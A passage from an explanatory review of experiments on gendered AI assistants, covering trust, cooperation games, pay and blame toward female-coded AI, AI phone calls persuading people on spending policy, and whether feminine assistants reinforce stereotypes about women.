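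### Private details and medical advice

Sharing private information with an assistant is another way of letting one's guard down. In the Chinese experiment, nearly 400 mothers also said how risky and how useful it seemed to share information with the caller, and whether they intended to. The voice's gender had no significant direct effect on any of these answers.

The researchers nevertheless argue that the voice matters indirectly. Mothers who rated the assistant as warmer saw more benefit in sharing, and those who saw more benefit were more willing to share. But the study randomized only the voice and the script. A mother who already thinks well of her hospital may rate warmth, benefit and willingness highly without any of them causing the others. In the researchers' model, mothers who thought the assistant more competent saw less risk, but warmth had no significant link with perceived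 risk (p = 0.22), so the model gives little reason to think that a warm voice makes sharing seem safer.

When an assistant gives medical advice, it is the source of the warning rather than the hazard, and following the advice is the precaution. A feminine persona could then make people less careful by giving the advice less authority. Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026), in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, asked 256 US adults to imagine having a dental implant. A lifelike AI avatar of a woman or a man then explained how to look after it. People's intention to follow the instructions averaged 6.36 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the avatar's gender made no significant difference overall (p = 0.57). The study also measured actual behavior by recording who watched the video again. About a quarter did, and the avatar's gender did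 not significantly affect how many.

Women intended to comply less when the avatar was a woman (6.37) than when it was a man (6.69). Men's answers differed slightly in the other direction (6.28 for the woman and 6.10 for the man). Benadof and colleagues had set out to test this interaction, which makes the result more credible, but it only just reached significance (p = 0.04) and most answers were near the top of the scale. It also conflicts with a finding in the University of Michigan's *Sound familiar?* (2025) that people trusted a self-driving car more when its voice matched their own gender.

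The clearest result in favour of a female persona comes from *Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction*. People who dealt with a robot presented as female rated their trust in it at 6.77 out of 9, against 5.97 for a male one, a gap of about half a standard deviation. They were also more willing to accept a challenging task (6.83 against 6.09). Accepting such a task is a kind of compliance, but it doesn't show that people would overlook the robot's mistakes.

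### Seeming human and seeming female

Giving a text chatbot a woman's voice makes it seem both more human and female. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites several experiments in which people trusted a system more when it had a voice than when it used only text. So if users trust a chatbot with a woman's voice more than a text-only one, the voice alone may explain the difference, regardless of its gender.

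Comparing a female voice with a male one does not fully isolate the effect of gender, because the voices may differ in other ways. Mahmood and Huang took their two voices from different websites, and participants thought the feminine one sounded more human (3.36 against 2.96 on a 5-point scale). That could be why it also seemed more competent.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied humanlike language with no gender in it. They gave 718 people seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version used humanlike wording, such as "how they think" where the other had "the mechanisms behind them". They used 13 measures to compare people's views before and after reading, including who is responsible for harm, whether AI will replace doctors and whether humans could lose control of it. With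 the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of the wording on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, so one reading session can change some views. This makes the null result somewhat more convincing, but it concerns descriptions of AI, and hearing an assistant speak may affect people more than reading about one. Hou and colleagues also do not rule out an effect of humanlike wording over months or years.

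Benadof and colleagues come closer to separating the two effects. In an earlier experiment with 650 people, every speaker was female and only her realism varied. Intention to follow the dental advice averaged 6.52 for a real woman, 6.53 for a lifelike avatar and 6.27 for a cartoonish one. The cartoonish avatar thus lowered the average by about a quarter of a point, whereas changing the avatar's gender in the later experiment shifted it by less than a tenth. When the researchers told viewers that AI had made the video, the cartoonish avatar no longer did significantly worse than the real woman.

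The hurricane claim was about how threatening something seems, and no experiment found so far has tested whether a gender cue changes how dangerous people think AI is. *AI as the femme fatale*, an opinion article in Verdict, argues that portraying AI as feminine makes it look safe, but cites no data. People in the LMU study distrusted AI partners labelled male, which fits the idea, but distrusting a partner in a game is very different from fearing AI. The questions about losing control that Hou and colleagues used may not be sensitive enough to detect an effect, since even the articles about catastrophe did not clearly change the answers.

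### An experiment on checking with real stakes

No experiment found so far has varied an assistant's gender and recorded whether people check its work when they stand to lose something that matters to them. In one feasible experiment, participants would use a talking assistant for two weeks to pay invoices from a budget, and keep whatever was left. The assistant would prepare each payment, and a few would contain an error, some costing the participant $1 and others $20. Before approving a payment, participants could open the original invoice, which would take half a minute, and the software would record whether they did.

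The researchers would randomly assign each person one of perhaps five female and five male voices. Pilot listeners would first have to agree that the two sets sounded equally human and clear. A third group would use the same assistant by text, with no name, to show how much difference having a voice makes, regardless of its gender. Any questions about warmth would come at the end so they didn't draw attention to the voice.

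The most important results would be how many payments people checked and how many of the wrong ones they approved. People with a female-voiced assistant might check fewer payments but skip only the obviously correct ones, without letting more mistakes through. Daily records would show whether a difference on the first day lasted once people had learned how often the assistant was wrong.

If 50% of people whose assistant had a male voice approved a given wrong payment, and 56% of those whose assistant had a female voice did, the experiment would need about 1,100 people per voice gender to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each person make many payments would reduce that number, but not by much if checking is as habitual as Yazan and colleagues found. Testing whether the gap is wider for $20 errors than for $1 errors would probably take even more people, because it means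 comparing two gaps.

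## AI partners and workers presented as female: cooperation, pay and blame

Three recent experiments used real money to measure whether people take advantage of a feminine-coded AI, how much they pay it, and how they judge it when it disappoints them.

### A game that rewards defection

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, ran the experiment behind LMU's report that people exploit AI partners labelled female. The final version appeared in *iScience* in 2025. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation. Two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate ("go team") or defect ("go solo"), and the points they earn are converted into money.

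| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 70 points each | 0 for you, 100 for your partner |
| **You defect** | 100 for you, 0 for your partner | 30 points each |

A player scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 100 points instead of 70 if the partner cooperates, and 30 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 30 points, when they could have had 70 each by cooperating. (The 0 for cooperating alone comes from a similar game in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*.)

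The 402 participants, 223 women and 179 men, lived in the United Kingdom and had passed a quiz on the rules, which another 55 people failed. Each participant played ten rounds, each with a new partner. The first two partners were labelled only as a human or a bot. The other eight, in random order, were humans and bots labelled female, male, non-binary or not identifying with any gender. Participants read that the bots had learned the game by watching people and playing one another, and then had to pick a gender that matched their experience.

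The partners were fictional, and a computer chose their moves at random, so those moves could not explain a difference between labels. The only gender cue was a line of text with an icon.

### Telling exploitation from distrust

A player may defect to profit from a partner they expect to cooperate, or to avoid getting 0 points against one they expect to defect. To distinguish these motives, Bazazi and colleagues asked participants to predict their partner's choice in every round. They counted a defection as exploitation if the participant expected the partner to cooperate, and mostly interpreted it as distrust if the participant expected the partner to defect.

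The paper reports exploitation as a share of defections. For example, participants defected against 45% of the female-labelled bots, and 53.6% of those defections were exploitation, so participants exploited these bots in 24% of all rounds with them. The table converts the other results the same way.

| Partner's label | Participant cooperated | Exploitation | Defected, expecting defection |
|---|---|---|---|
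| Human, female | 62% | 16% | 22% |
| Bot, female | 55% | 24% | 21% |
| Human, male | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| Bot, male | 40% | 15% | 45% |

Participants exploited female-labelled AI more than women, as LMU's announcement stressed, but they also exploited male-labelled AI more than men. Labelling the partner a bot raised exploitation by about 8 percentage points for either gender, and labelling it female raised exploitation by about 9 points for both humans and bots. There was almost no interaction between the two effects, though with this many participants that estimate could be off by about 7 points in either direction. Female-labelled bots were exploited most because both effects applied to them, and the results give no sign of a special hostility to female machines.

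Participants also cooperated most with partners labelled female. A bot that always cooperated would have averaged 38.5 points per round (55% of 70) when labelled female and 28.2 when labelled male.

Both findings come from what participants expected their partners to do. Counting humans and bots together, participants predicted cooperation from 73% of female-labelled partners and 40% of male-labelled ones. When they predicted cooperation, they defected 27.6% of the time against both female and male partners. So the female label led them to expect cooperation more often, which gave them more chances to exploit it, but it doesn't seem to have made them more willing to do so. Participants were more willing to exploit bots, though. When they predicted cooperation, they defected against 33% of bots and 25% of humans.

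This also blurs the line between exploitation and distrust. Someone who cares only about their own score will defect every time. Bazazi and colleagues would classify that person as exploiting partners they expect to cooperate and distrusting the rest, although the motive is the same in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that a player who expects defection may be acting from self-interest.

The expectations look like a stereotype. *Large losses from little lies* reports that people playing this game with other humans expect women to cooperate substantially more than men. Yet Bazazi and colleagues cite a review of 272 studies that found no significant overall difference between the sexes. In their experiment, women cooperated 5 to 8 percentage points more often than men, while participants expected a difference of 33 points. Participants applied much the same exaggerated belief to software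 that had supposedly chosen its own label.

The paper's figures imply that men exploited female-labelled bots more often than women did, in about 30% of rounds compared with about 20%. Both men and women cooperated more often with female-labelled bots than with male-labelled ones (61% compared with 44% for women, and 48% compared with 36% for men).

Bazazi and colleagues conclude that giving AI a gender can make people more cooperative, which doesn't fit their data well. They infer this because participants cooperated with bots almost as often as with humans (49% and 52%), whereas earlier experiments had found less cooperation with genderless AI than with humans. But their totals imply that in the first two rounds, before any gender labels appeared, participants cooperated with 56% of bots and 56% of humans. With the gender labels, the rate for bots fell to 48%. The drop may only mean that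 people cooperate less as a game goes on, since the unlabelled rounds always came first, but it gives no reason to think that gender labels helped.

### Johan and Johanna

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Limerick reported that people paid a female AI assistant less than a male one for identical work. *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes the experiment, which was published in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*. In a virtual-reality office, 189 participants worked on tasks with AI assistants. They received real money to divide between themselves and the assistant.

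In *Identical AI assistants, unequal pay* (Kitson, 2026), the four assistants all used the same OpenAI language model. One was a text chatbot, one was a desk robot with no face or movement, and two were humanlike figures called Johan and Johanna. Johan sat at the participant's virtual desk in jeans and a T-shirt and spoke with a male voice. Together, his name, body and voice indicate gender much more strongly than a label on a screen would.

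Johanna received 10.25% less than Johan. Tilo (2026), in *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds*, quotes the paper's finding that both women and men paid Johanna less. Johanna and Johan both earned significantly more than the desk robot.

Despite the gap, participants showed no significant difference in how much they trusted the two assistants, Johan and Johanna, or in how much credit they gave them for the work. Euronews reported in *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) that people tend to trust male agents more, but the passages Tilo quotes contradict this.

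The 10.25% figure is imprecise. The paper reports a significant gap, but if the gap only just reached significance, its margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero or close to 20%. If each participant worked with only one of the four assistants, about 47 people paid each assistant, and a difference had to reach roughly 0.4 standard deviations to be significant. In that case the gap is probably overstated, like those in the small tutor and hurricane experiments. If each participant worked with several assistants, the comparison was more precise, but participants could more easily guess its purpose.

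A bigger problem is that participants found Johanna less human-like than Johan. They paid the humanlike figures more than the robot, so this difference could explain some or all of the gap in pay. It is also surprising, because Bazazi and colleagues cite research in which people saw female bots as more human than male ones, and Mahmood and Huang's participants thought the same of the feminine voice in their shopping experiment. Perhaps something about this particular figure, such as a stiff face or a flat voice, put people off, which would be a stimulus confound. Or perhaps people saw Johanna as less human because she looked like a woman, in which case the rating is part of the bias. As with voices, testing several matched figures of each gender would help separate these explanations.

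In interviews, participants said they had no preference for female or male attributes in an AI and supported fairness. This fits the prediction, drawn from the hurricane study, that a feminine name affects even people who reject the stereotype. But an interviewee who did prefer Johan might not admit it. A better test would be whether the people who claimed no preference underpaid Johanna as much as everyone else did.

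Tilo compares the result with the worldwide gap of about 18% between women's and men's earnings. The two figures measure different things, because the worldwide figure covers women and men in all sorts of jobs, while Johan and Johanna did the same job.

### Managers who withhold a bonus

In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) reversed the roles by having the AI decide about the participant's money. They put 556 US adults, recruited online, in teams of three. Each team had four minutes to discuss a cartoon puzzle in a text chat and agree which of five suspects was a robber. A manager would then pick the best player, who got an extra £0.50 on top of about £1.80 for the session.

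The manager was presented as either an experienced human or a trained AI, and as female, male or of unspecified gender. The manager was again fictitious, and the winner was chosen at random. Afterwards, participants rated the manager from 0 to 10 on trustworthiness, competence and fairness, and said whether they would work with a similar one again.

Before the decision, participants rated managers in general at around 7, with little difference between female and male ones. Afterward, winners thought better of their manager and losers thought worse. The table shows how many points lower losers rated each kind of manager for fairness than winners rated a male human manager. The figures control for participants' earlier opinions, age, education and view of their own contribution.

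| Manager | Women who got no bonus | Men who got no bonus |
|---|---|---|
| AI, female | −3.5 | −2.9 |
| AI, male | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| AI, gender unspecified | −3.6 | −2.0 |
| Human, female | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| Human, male | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Human, gender unspecified | −2.3 | −0.7 |

Among the losers, women rated the female AI manager 2.1 points lower than the male AI manager, and men rated it 1.5 points lower. For human managers, the gap was 0.6 points among women and 1.1 among men. Cui and Yasseri conclude that participants penalised female AI managers most, for being both female and AI.

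They don't test directly whether the gap is wider for AI managers than for human ones. It is 1.6 points wider for AI managers among women and 0.4 points wider among men, but fewer than 30 losing participants of each gender rated each kind of manager, so the margin of error on both figures is about 2 points. Among women, the gap is also wider for AI managers on the other three ratings. Among men, the gaps in competence and in willingness to work with the manager again are almost the same for AI and human managers. The gap between female and male AI managers is more convincing, since it is large among both women and men.

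It is less clear whether this is a penalty for femininity. Women rated the AI of unspecified gender as harshly as the female AI. Their ratings look more like a male advantage, in which an AI manager that refuses a bonus seems unfair unless it is labeled male. Men rated the unspecified AI between the male and female ones.

The paper also reports that male managers gained more than female ones from awarding a bonus. The evidence is thin, because only about 14 winners of each gender rated each kind of manager. Neither women nor men rated any manager who awarded a bonus as significantly more or less fair than the male human manager.

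Participants' views of their own work also affected whom they blamed. For each point that a losing woman rated her own contribution above her teammates', she rated a human manager 0.75 points less fair and an AI manager 0.44 points less fair. For men, the drops were similar (0.38 for a human and 0.44 for an AI). Women who felt overlooked blamed a human manager more than an AI, perhaps because they expected a human to notice good work.

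Participants in this experiment read that each gendered AI had learned only from groups of people of that gender. A person who believes that women and men judge teamwork differently could therefore take the gender label as information about how the AI made its choice, which the name and voice of a commercial assistant don't provide.

### How the three results compare

| | Cooperation game | Pay study | Manager study |
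|---|---|---|---|
| **What participants did** | Cooperated or defected | Divided money with the assistant | Rated the manager |
| **Participants' own stake** | A bonus averaging £3.91 over the game | Whatever they gave the assistant | A £0.50 award, already decided |
| **Female AI compared with male AI** | 9 points more exploitation, 15 points more cooperation | 10.25% less pay | 1.5 to 2.1 points lower for fairness after a refusal |
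| **Women compared with men** | 9 points more exploitation, 23 points more cooperation | No human assistants | 0.6 to 1.1 points lower for fairness after a refusal |

Only two of the experiments can show whether people are harder on female AI than on women. In the game, the gender gap in exploitation was the same for AI and human partners. The manager study found a wider gender gap for AI than for humans, but the difference may be due to chance.

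In the game, defecting against a human appeared to take money from a real person, while a bot has nothing to spend money on. That is a sensible reason to exploit bots more than humans, but it doesn't explain why people would exploit a "female" bot more than a "male" one. Bazazi and colleagues added waiting times of one to five seconds to make the human partners believable, but admitted that participants might still have become suspicious after meeting so many in quick succession. If they did, the experiment understates how differently people treat humans and bots.

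In the Limerick study, money for Johanna came out of the participant's own share and went to a program that could not use it. A participant interested only in money would have given both assistants nothing. The payments are therefore closer to a tip than a wage, and measure courtesy or a sense of fairness more than what people think the work is worth. In the manager study, a participant did receive the £0.50, but the ratings came afterwards and cost nothing.

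Critics can object that a label matters more when people know nothing else about their partner, and the bots in the game never said anything. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants exchanged two rounds of messages with each partner before choosing, and knew whether it was a human or a machine. They cooperated with fair AI agents about as often as with humans, but less often with agents that were selfish or that cooperated almost unconditionally. How a machine behaves can therefore matter more than the fact that it is a machine, and it might matter more than a gender label too. The objection is weaker against the Limerick study, where people set the pay for an assistant they had worked with.

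Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Before the game, a survey asked for the sex on their passport, their gender identity and how strongly they identified with it, from 1 to 100. They then met eight partners who differed only in type and gender. Cui and Yasseri's participants rated female and male managers on the same four qualities before they met their own manager. Some participants may therefore have hidden a bias, while others may have acted as they thought the researchers wanted, so the results could understate or overstate bias.

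Because the order of the gender labels was random, researchers could partly check this in the game's data by analysing only the first gender-labelled partner each participant met, before the pattern became obvious. Each label would then have about 50 participants. Combining humans and bots would give about 100 for each gender, enough to detect a cooperation difference as large as the 19 points in the full data, but probably not the smaller difference in exploitation.

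Nationality may also matter. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 49% of Americans cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI, while in Japan the two rates were within a percentage point. If willingness to exploit machines differs this much between countries, results from British players may not hold elsewhere, and the gender gap may not either.

Finally, the sums were small. If all ten rounds counted towards the bonus, a player gained about 24p by exploiting a cooperative partner. People may follow a passing prejudice when so little is at stake, and think harder when they could lose a month's rent. But most everyday dealings with an assistant also have low stakes, so the small payments are a more serious weakness in predicting how a company would treat an AI that negotiates its contracts.

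## AI callers arguing about politics: a large test that found no effect of voice

In May and June 2025, about 4,300 US adults took a phone call from an AI that tried to change their minds about government spending. Some heard a male voice and others a female one. Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 that the voice's gender did not significantly affect how persuasive the AI was. Their experiment had more than twenty times as many participants as the pay study with Johan and Johanna.

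### How an AI caller separates the voice from the words

Much research finds that women are less persuasive than men about politics, although the evidence is mixed. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more* (Dolan, 2026) describes two common explanations. One is role congruity, which implies that listeners take a woman less seriously on a subject they associate with men, such as defence. The other is that women and men differ in word choice, pitch, loudness and pace. In ordinary conversation a woman's voice and phrasing occur together, and even trained actors struggle to change one without the other.

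*Perceived gender and political persuasion* reports an attempt to separate the effects of apparent gender and writing style in text. During the 2020 Democratic primaries, people discussed politics on an anonymous chat platform, and some were given an avatar of the opposite gender. When the avatars were accurate, men were clearly more influential than women. Women who appeared as men did not gain influence, as they should have if apparent gender alone caused the gap, and they may have lost some. The researchers suspect that a clash between apparent gender and writing style puts people off.

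An AI caller avoids most of this problem because it produces the words before the voice. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how software transcribed what the participant said, GPT-4o (an OpenAI language model) wrote a reply to the transcript, and a synthetic voice read it aloud. All the callers used the same instructions, so there was no reason to expect more tentative arguments from the female-voiced ones.

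The words still varied from call to call because the AI responded to each participant. If people had interrupted the female voices more, those conversations would have gone differently, but that difference would be an effect of the voice and so belongs in the comparison. A subtler problem is that the same words may suit one voice better than another. Focus groups described by West and colleagues found this when a male voice read a script written for a female one.

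### What happened before and after the calls

Participants first completed an online survey about spending on national defence and on aid to the poor, two issues that divide Americans fairly evenly. For each issue, they said whether the spending does more harm or good, whether the government should increase or decrease it, and whether it strengthens democracy. The researchers combined the three answers into one attitude score, so a careless answer to any single question would matter less.

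They then grouped participants by gender and party and randomly assigned them within each group. This kept, for example, Republican women from hearing mostly male voices by chance. Half the participants discussed defence and the other half aid. In a call of two or three minutes, the AI asked for the participant's view and gave several arguments for the opposite view. The researchers then measured attitudes again.

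Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, though the caller did not repeat this. The experiment therefore provides only limited evidence about women in politics, because people might apply a stereotype to a woman but not to a machine. The condition is right for studying AI assistants, because their users generally know they are talking to an AI.

On average, attitudes moved towards the position the AI argued for, but some of that movement might have happened without a call. People who give an unusually extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. The AI always argued against the participant's view, so a milder answer counted as a move towards the AI's position. This should affect both voices equally and therefore not distort the comparison between them.

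Attitudes shifted more on defence than on aid to the poor. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the topic of the call caused the difference, but the AI may have had better arguments about defence. Women also changed their minds more than men. The researchers treat this result as an association because they could not assign listeners' gender at random. Women in the sample may, for instance, have started with less firmly held opinions.

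### How large an effect the result rules out

A null result (no significant difference) can occur because there is no effect or because the experiment was too small to detect one. The 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus its margin of error, helps to distinguish these cases by showing which effects are reasonably compatible with the data.

Suppose two experiments each find exactly zero difference in persuasion between a female and a male voice. With 40 participants, as in the 1997 tutor experiment, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.64 to +0.64 standard deviations, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial effect. If the true difference were 0.64, a random listener to the more persuasive voice would end up more persuaded than a random listener to the other 67 times in 100. With 4,300 participants, the interval runs from −0.06 to +0.06. A difference of 0.06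 would lower that figure to 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the voices were equally persuasive.

These intervals are calculated from the number of participants, not taken from published estimates. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers makes the comparison more precise. If attitudes before and after the call correlate at 0.8, which is plausible for answers given so close together, the margin of error falls from 0.06 to about 0.04. A nonsignificant estimate could be up to 0.04 away from zero, so on these assumptions the experiment rules out a voice effect larger than about 0.08 standard deviations, or larger than 0.04 if the estimate was close to zero. Many of the smaller experiments on assistants could detect only effects several times that size.

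An effect of 0.08 standard deviations would be tiny compared with how much people's opinions differ, but it may not be tiny compared with how much a conversation changes them. On a 0-to-100 attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25, it would be two points. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.51. If the phone calls had effects of similar size, a two-point advantage for one voice would matter to a campaign making millions of calls.

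A null result also means little if the measure can't detect change. Here the attitude scores did change, and changed more on one topic than on the other, so the measure was sensitive enough to detect differences between groups.

An average effect close to zero can hide an interaction, as in the example of Emma and James. In *The sound of persuasion*, the working-paper version of the study, Busby's team reported "important penalties" for female-coded voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. Век is more cautious, describing the penalty as small and noting that it came from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs further testing.

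The penalty and the null result are compatible, because a penalty of 0.08 in half the calls would lower the overall average for female voices by only 0.04. But the evidence is much weaker for the penalty than for the null result, because a comparison within a quarter of the sample, such as the calls that argued for more defence spending, has twice the margin of error of a comparison using the whole sample.

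The null result also covers only two topics, defence and aid. Anderson-Nilsson and Clayton (2021), in *Gender and policy persuasion*, randomly varied the gender of two politicians from the respondent's own party in four policy debates. They found strong effects that depended on the respondent's party and gender, especially in the debate about access to birth control. A woman politician may seem to speak about birth control from experience, which a female-voiced AI can't do. Even so, voice may matter more on subjects other than defence and aid.

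### Why one voice per gender is not enough

Busby's team used 14 synthetic voices with various accents. Many experiments use only one voice per gender, so some other difference between the two voices can easily be mistaken for an effect of gender.

The study of introverted and extroverted voices, *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, shows how this can happen. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology asked people online to take a personality test and record themselves reading aloud. They got 11 usable recordings, six from men and five from women. For each gender, they picked the speakers with the highest and lowest extroversion scores, then cloned each chosen voice with the same software and settings.

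The listeners were 388 students from one computing course, most of them men. Each heard two voices of the same gender read the same passage about job burnout and rated how extroverted each voice seemed. The clearest comparison uses only the voice each student heard first. If every student who heard one female voice first is paired with every student who heard the other first, the same voice is rated more extroverted in about 83% of the pairs. For the male voices, the figure is 49%, about what chance would produce.

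The results for female and male voices rest on recordings of two women and two men, too few to conclude that personality is easier to hear in women's voices. One man's southern accent may have affected the ratings. Someone who scores high for extroversion on a questionnaire also may not sound extroverted, and the researchers did not measure whether the voices differed in pitch or pace as intended. They acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations.

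A single pair of voices can mislead badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose eight voices argue for the same policy, and so many people hear each one that chance differences between listeners are negligible. The table gives the average change in attitude, in points.

| | Voice 1 | Voice 2 | Voice 3 | Voice 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Female** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| **Male** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

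Gender makes no difference on average. But a researcher who compares female voice 4 with male voice 1 will find the female voice 6 points more persuasive, while one who compares female voice 1 with male voice 4 will find it 5 points less persuasive. Of the 16 possible pairs, the female voice is more persuasive in seven, the male voice is more persuasive in seven, and the two tie in the other two. Recruiting more participants would not fix this, because it would only measure the gap between the two chosen voices more precisely.

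Using more voices makes the comparison between genders more precise. If the persuasiveness of voices of the same gender varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, in the units used for the phone calls, then testing one voice per gender creates a margin of error of about 0.14 from the choice of voices alone, however many people listen. With seven voices per gender, it falls to about 0.05. If Busby's 14 voices were evenly split between female and male, allowing for this variation would raise the margin of error from 0.04 to about 0.06 for conclusions about female and male voices in general. The two sets of voices would also need a similar mix of accents, or the effects of accent and gender could still be confused.

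Researchers could choose better sets of voices if they knew beforehand how listeners perceive each one. In the *LLM Voice Pilot* at BYU, where Busby works, researchers are studying voices that vary in gender, race, accent and nationality. They look at how persuasive, competent and warm each voice seems, and what political views listeners attribute to it. With these data, an experimenter could match female and male voices on the other traits.

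### Why persuasion might escape the bias

The results of the phone calls seem to conflict with the experiments in which people paid a female AI less or found it less credible on masculine tasks. They also conflict with an experiment by Nass's team in which a synthetic male voice giving advice influenced people more than a female one. Several hypotheses could explain the difference.

People who rate or pay an assistant have to consider the assistant itself, while people who answer a question about defence spending may be thinking only about defence spending. Their answers may then depend mostly on the arguments and little on the voice. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat skilled human persuaders largely because it supplied more information more quickly. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it once it had to keep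 to human speed and message length. This supports the idea that content matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that voice matters little. If people do respond mainly to the arguments, the voice should matter more when the AI has few or weak ones.

A female voice could also have opposite effects on persuasion, increasing it by making the caller more likeable and reducing it by making the caller less authoritative. Asking participants to rate the caller's warmth and competence after the call would show whether the voices differed on both.

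The bias could also affect opinions less than it affects ratings. Suppose a female voice lowers a caller's credibility by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of credibility adds 0.2 to the change in attitude. The voice would then reduce persuasion by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which might go undetected even in an experiment with 4,300 people.

Or the earlier results may be partly due to small samples and few stimuli. A pay study with 14 different figures instead of only Johan and Johanna might have found a smaller gap or none. This can't explain the results of the cooperation game, though, where the partners had no voice or body and differed only in their labels.

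To help choose between these hypotheses, the phone experiment could also ask each participant to rate the caller after the call and divide a small sum of money with it. If callers with female voices persuaded people as well as those with male voices but received lower ratings or less money, neither the choice of voices nor the sample size could explain why persuasion differed from the other outcomes, since both would be the same for every outcome.

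## Whether feminine assistants reinforce stereotypes about women

The experiments on cooperation, pay and persuasion measured how people treat a machine. Many critics of feminine assistants worry more about spillover, in which years of giving orders to a female-sounding helper change what people expect of real women.

### The argument step by step

One argument is that children who hear a feminine assistant take thousands of commands come to associate women's voices with service. Suppose a family has a smart speaker called Emma in the kitchen. Several times a day someone tells it to set a timer or add milk to the shopping list, and it responds in a cheerful voice whatever their tone. According to the argument, a child who grows up with it might later expect a female colleague to take the notes at every meeting and resent it when she refuses.

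The best-supported part of the argument is that people order female-sounding helpers about and sometimes treat them worse than male ones. The review *The Impact of Pedagogical Agents' Gender on Academic Learning* describes two studies by Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam. In one, a female virtual character received several violent sexual propositions and rape threats, while a male one received a few sexual propositions, none of them violent. The other study used several pairs of characters of different ages and races, and users directed significantly more sexual talk, swear words and comments about appearance at the female ones.

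The evidence that feminine assistants teach users to associate women with service is mostly indirect. Psychologists expect people to link things they often encounter together, as Calvin Lai argued in the UNESCO publication. But someone who hears a female voice from every assistant may learn to expect assistants to sound female without learning to associate women with service.

The size of any change also depends on whether people learn from individuals or from encounters. Suppose someone knows 200 women, meets 20 of them in service jobs, and uses three female-sounding assistants. If the assistants count as women, the share of women who serve rises only from 10% to about 11%. But if the same person has 30 conversations a day with women, three of them with someone who is serving, and also gives the assistants 15 commands a day, the share of encounters that involve serving rises from 10% to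 40%. Neither share changes if the person doesn't think of the assistants as women.

Evidence for the last step, in which users expect more service from real women, is the scarcest.

### Two versions of the risk

Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, describe the risk that feminine assistants make the job of assistant seem inherently female. In their example, a user called Jack asks "Jannine" to book a table for dinner, and Jannine replies that his wish is its command.

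They class this as an "observed risk", meaning a well-documented problem. In the same chapter, they class over-reliance on humanlike systems and the loss of private information as only "anticipated". Their examples, however, show how companies portray assistants, not how users change. One is a study of five South Korean voice assistants, which found that all had female voices, described themselves as beautiful and went along with sexual objectification.

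Gabriel and colleagues focus on users, and describe as hypothetical the risk that people will apply associations learned from assistants to other humans. They want research on whether an assistant's submissive replies to hostile users create expectations of other people, and whether such expectations transfer more readily as assistants become more humanlike. A risk can therefore be classed as observed in one publication and hypothetical in another because the first covers how women are portrayed and the second covers the consequences of that portrayal.

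Popular accounts often say that abuse of assistants both reflects and reinforces misogyny. Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'* states that abusive exchanges with assistants "mirror and reinforce real-world misogyny", but then describes the spread of this abuse offline only as a risk.

### Direct tests of spillover

In the most direct test so far, *Gendered Robots Can Change Children's Gender Stereotyping*, Song-Nichols and Young (2020) randomly assigned 45 children aged 6 to 8 to watch one of two cartoon videos, each about 90 seconds long. Both introduced three female robots that would supposedly soon work in homes and businesses. In one video the robots were a house cleaner, a nurse and a secretary, with hobbies such as knitting and traits such as "loving and gentle". In the other they were a truck driver, a construction worker and a scientist, who liked fixing cars and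 were brave or really smart.

Before and after the video, the children answered 36 questions, such as whether only men, only women or both should be florists. A third of the questions asked about robots instead of people. The table shows the average share of answers that matched the stereotype.

| Robots in the video | Children | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical (cleaner, nurse, secretary) | 21 | 46% | 52% |
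| Counter-stereotypical (truck driver, construction worker, scientist) | 24 | 46% | 41% |

The two groups ended up 11 percentage points apart, or about four answers out of 36, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p < 0.001). It remained significant when Song-Nichols and Young left out the questions about robots (p = 0.002), so the children had applied what they saw to people. It also remained significant, though less clearly, without the questions about jobs and hobbies shown in the videos (p = 0.026).

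This is evidence of spillover, but the videos gave a much more explicit message than most assistants do. They described what each robot did, liked and was like, whereas a speaker that reads out the weather in a female voice gives no such details. The children also answered straight after watching, so the effect may have faded by the next day. No group watched human characters, and Song-Nichols and Young acknowledge that any cartoon figure with an obvious gender might have had the same effect, so the result may not be specific to robots.

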